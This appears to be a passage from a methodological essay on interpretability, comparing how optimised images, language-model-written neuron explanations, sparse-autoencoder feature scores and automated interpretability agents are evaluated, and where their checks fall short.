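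These accuracies come from an easy version of the task, because the two photographs in each trial came from opposite ends of the channel's range. The task did not test whether people could predict moderate responses, and Borowski and colleagues note that the most extreme images may leave out features that evoke, say, 70 per cent of the maximum. Photographs may also have had an advantage as references because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain how units respond to natural images.

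In the covering task, always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was right 63 per cent of the time, almost as often as people with references. The two researchers scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The size of the square may partly explain them, because a square of fixed size cannot cover exactly the part that drives a unit. People may also misjudge which parts matter, as they might have with the neck of Tanaka's pear.

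### Images that do not match a unit's normal behaviour

Geirhos and colleagues altered InceptionV1 so that the optimised images for its output units showed patterns unrelated to what normally activated them. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In another network, they made the optimised images for all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. They think such tampering may be rare in practice, but their results show that a unit's optimised image can be completely unrelated to its response to photographs. Someone auditing a network they did not train should therefore not rely on these images.

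They also tested an unaltered network. For each class of object, they compared how the optimised image and photographs of that class activated every layer. They scaled the results so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimised images scored close to 0 through about the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. An optimised image of a cat and a photograph of a cat therefore activate the "cat" unit largely through different activity in the earlier layers.

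A neurophysiologist could not run this check, because it would require recordings from most of the cells between the eye and the neuron under study. Geirhos and colleagues present the check as necessary but not sufficient. They recommend using optimised images to form ideas about a unit, but not to confirm them.

### Written explanations scored by simulation

For language models, researchers have replaced people with another language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a smaller and older model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, describe the procedure:

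1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and record how strongly the neuron activates on each token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. Show GPT-4 the 20 texts that activate the neuron most and ask for a short explanation.
3. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and ask it to predict the activation for every token in a set of test texts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is the explanation's score.

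A correlation does not depend on scale, so predictions that are all half the true value still score 1. The score therefore measures how well an explanation predicts which tokens activate the neuron more than others, not how strongly the neuron can respond.

Most explanations scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary, more than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's responses to them.

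Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined a random sample of 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. To look for false positives, they generated 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation, put them into sentences and checked whether the neuron activated. To look for false negatives, they searched a large collection of texts for words that activated the neuron and checked whether these fitted the explanation. One neuron was supposed to respond to days of the week, but it responded in a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, and not in one about Thursday.

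On average, the neurons activated on 64 per cent of the examples that fitted their explanations (precision), and the explanations covered 50 per cent of the examples that activated the neurons (recall). Among these 300, a higher score from GPT-4 did not go with better results (correlation −0.1), which is partly to be expected because all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1.

Huang and colleagues show how an explanation can score well and still be half wrong. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score came from ten texts, five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. If one text in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 1 in 2,000, so the score will almost never reveal the mistake.

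Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's answers as the explanations implied. Suppose a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is", and a researcher replaces one neuron's activation with the value it has when the prompt contains 2000. If this neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. In tasks such as naming capitals and changing the tense of verbs, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons whose activity closely tracked the concept had much more effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, so part of the problem may be that single neurons are too small a unit to study. Searches for a neuron's preferred stimulus measured only what made the cell fire, so they had no equivalent of this test.

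### What the top examples leave out

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* what is wrong with scoring an explanation only on a unit's top examples. Their example is a unit that activates on pets. The test set has six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and only the dogs and the cat activate the unit.

| Explanation | Recall: activating pictures that fit it | Precision: fitting pictures that activate the unit |
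| --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 67 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Cat | 33 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Pet | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Animal | 100 per cent | 50 per cent |

Someone who sees only the top examples, the two dogs and the cat, will find "animal" as accurate as "pet". The bear, the monkey and the flamingo show that "animal" is too broad. Looking only at the top examples repeats the error of reporting only a neuron's best stimulus. A correct description must cover the best stimulus, but a description that is too broad can cover it too, and only weaker stimuli can rule that description out.

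Oikarinen and colleagues also tested 18 ways of scoring explanations. They either removed some of the correct labels at random, which made the concept too narrow, or added wrong ones, which made it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases, but only five of the 18 did. Correlation was one of the five, though it failed when they calculated it on a mixture of top and random examples, as Bills and colleagues often did.

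Researchers still rely on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues report that evaluations with human raters typically cover only these inputs. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the top images as the existing basis for written explanations of features in vision models.

### Scoring sparse-autoencoder features

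Researchers have since applied automated explanation to the features of sparse autoencoders. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) did this on a large scale and aimed for explanations that hold for a wider range of texts than the top examples. The scoring model can answer a simpler question, such as whether the feature activates anywhere in a text, instead of predicting an activation for every token.

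*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a short version of this test. GPT-4o-mini describes the texts that activate a neuron most, then uses the description to sort 20 held-out texts, of which 10 activate the neuron and 10 don't. Accuracy averaged 87 per cent over 100 random neurons.

A test on equal numbers of active and silent texts can hide many false positives, because most neurons and features are silent in nearly all texts. Suppose a feature is active in one text in 1,000, and its description matches 90 per cent of the active texts and 5 per cent of the silent ones. The description is 92.5 per cent accurate on the equal mixture. But in 100,000 ordinary texts it matches 90 active texts and 4,995 silent ones, so the feature is active in fewer than 2 per cent of the texts that match.

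*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter test. The explaining model receives up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the feature's range of activations, which includes weak responses. The researchers take the test examples from separate articles and include texts in which the feature is silent but a similar feature activates. For the feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", such texts are more likely to contain "stop" in other contexts, which would show that the explanation "the word stop" is too broad. Two language models write explanations, and each tests the other's.

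All these methods end the search for an explanation after a fixed procedure, whatever the score, so a lucky result cannot end it early, just as with a fixed set of shapes. But the score for a single feature may still be unreliable if the test is short. *From Activation to Intervention* uses five pairs of images per feature, and random guessing would get all five right for about 31 of every 1,000 features.

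A high score may also come from how researchers prepared the test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied stored tests on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of features. In these tests, a language model is given a short text with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the explanation. Neuronpedia trims most of the activating texts so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

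The exact figure is uncertain because Chen had to reconstruct the marks, which Neuronpedia does not store. If the marks in the silent texts were in random positions, the rule would score 0.880. Another rule, which used only the number of marks and not their positions, scored 0.969.

Like Kalfas and colleagues' pixel model, these rules scored well only because of how researchers had prepared the test items. Chen found little sign that the language models relied on the position of the marks, but only 16 test items per model could have revealed such reliance. The result shows that a high score on such a test does not prove that the explanation helped, though it does not prove that the published scores are wrong.

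Shuffling the explanations gives a better check. On texts cut at random positions, one scoring model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it had the right explanations and at 0.013 when it had shuffled ones. Chen recommends reporting every score beside the best score that a rule can reach without the explanation. Comparisons between studies also need care, because *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices such as which collection of texts to use affected scores more than the autoencoder's design did.

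### Agents that design their own tests

Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an automated agent that looks at the images that activate a unit most, proposes an explanation, and then generates new images or edits existing ones to test it. After MAIA answers, a separate language model writes descriptions of new images that should or should not activate the unit. MAIA's developers also tested it on artificial units whose correct explanations they knew, as Knoblich and Riesenhuber had done with Tanaka's reduction.

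The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) proposes an explanation of a feature, generates test cases that might prove it wrong, and revises the explanation. It has an explicit stopping rule, which by default is a target of 80 per cent accuracy on 24 test cases, or at least 20 correct predictions.

This is a better stopping rule than a plateau in activation, because it tests how well the explanation predicts new responses. But an agent that keeps revising until it passes can stop on a lucky result. An explanation that is right 70 per cent of the time has about an 11 per cent chance of getting at least 20 of 24 cases right. If the agent writes five explanations of this quality and tests each on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 45 per cent. An explanation that passes will have a reported accuracy of at least 83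 per cent, although its true accuracy is 70. As with the best of 500 stimuli, the remedy is to test the explanation that passed again on new cases.

An agent that learns from earlier features may also favour the kinds of explanation that worked for them. DAFI, the agent in *From Input to Output* (2026), revises explanations of what activates a feature and of how the feature affects the model's output, and measures its progress with three scores. It saves successful revisions and applies the patterns it finds in them to later features, which should save time but may introduce this bias. Similarly, Desimone and colleagues included six brushes among their 14 objects because brushes had worked before.

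### Where the checks came from

The test for borrowing from the previous section gives the following results for these rules and checks.

| Rule or check | Reason or source given | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find out which parts of an input matter | Research on counterfactual explanations (Zimmermann and colleagues) | Independent |
| Repeat a search from different starting images | The mathematics of optimisation (Erhan and colleagues) | Independent |
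| Test an explanation on new data | The risk of overfitting (Oikarinen and colleagues) | Independent |
| Look for false positives and false negatives | Standard measures of classification (Huang and colleagues) | Independent |
| Check whether hand-picked units are typical | A review of networks as models of biological vision (Borowski and colleagues) | Partly borrowed |
| Stop when separate searches give the same explanation | None | Missing from the scoring methods above |

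One check was partly borrowed from Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who questioned in a 2015 review whether the attractive images in publications were representative. Borowski and colleagues cited him and tested this. People predicted the responses of hand-picked channels only slightly better than those of randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Both studies of human predictions also call their experiments psychophysical, which places them in the tradition of measuring perception with simple, repeated choices. They therefore borrowed from vision research on human observers rather than from the searches in macaque cortex.

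The missing rule would be easy to add. After two language models have each explained the same feature, a third could judge whether the explanations describe the same thing. Agreement would be weak evidence if both models were given the same top examples, so each would need examples from a different collection of texts.

Neurophysiologists have also adopted optimised images from research on artificial networks. Geirhos and colleagues list Ponce and colleagues' experiments among the uses of feature visualization in neuroscience. In both fields, an optimised image may activate a unit by a different route from a natural image, but neurophysiologists have fewer ways to check for this.
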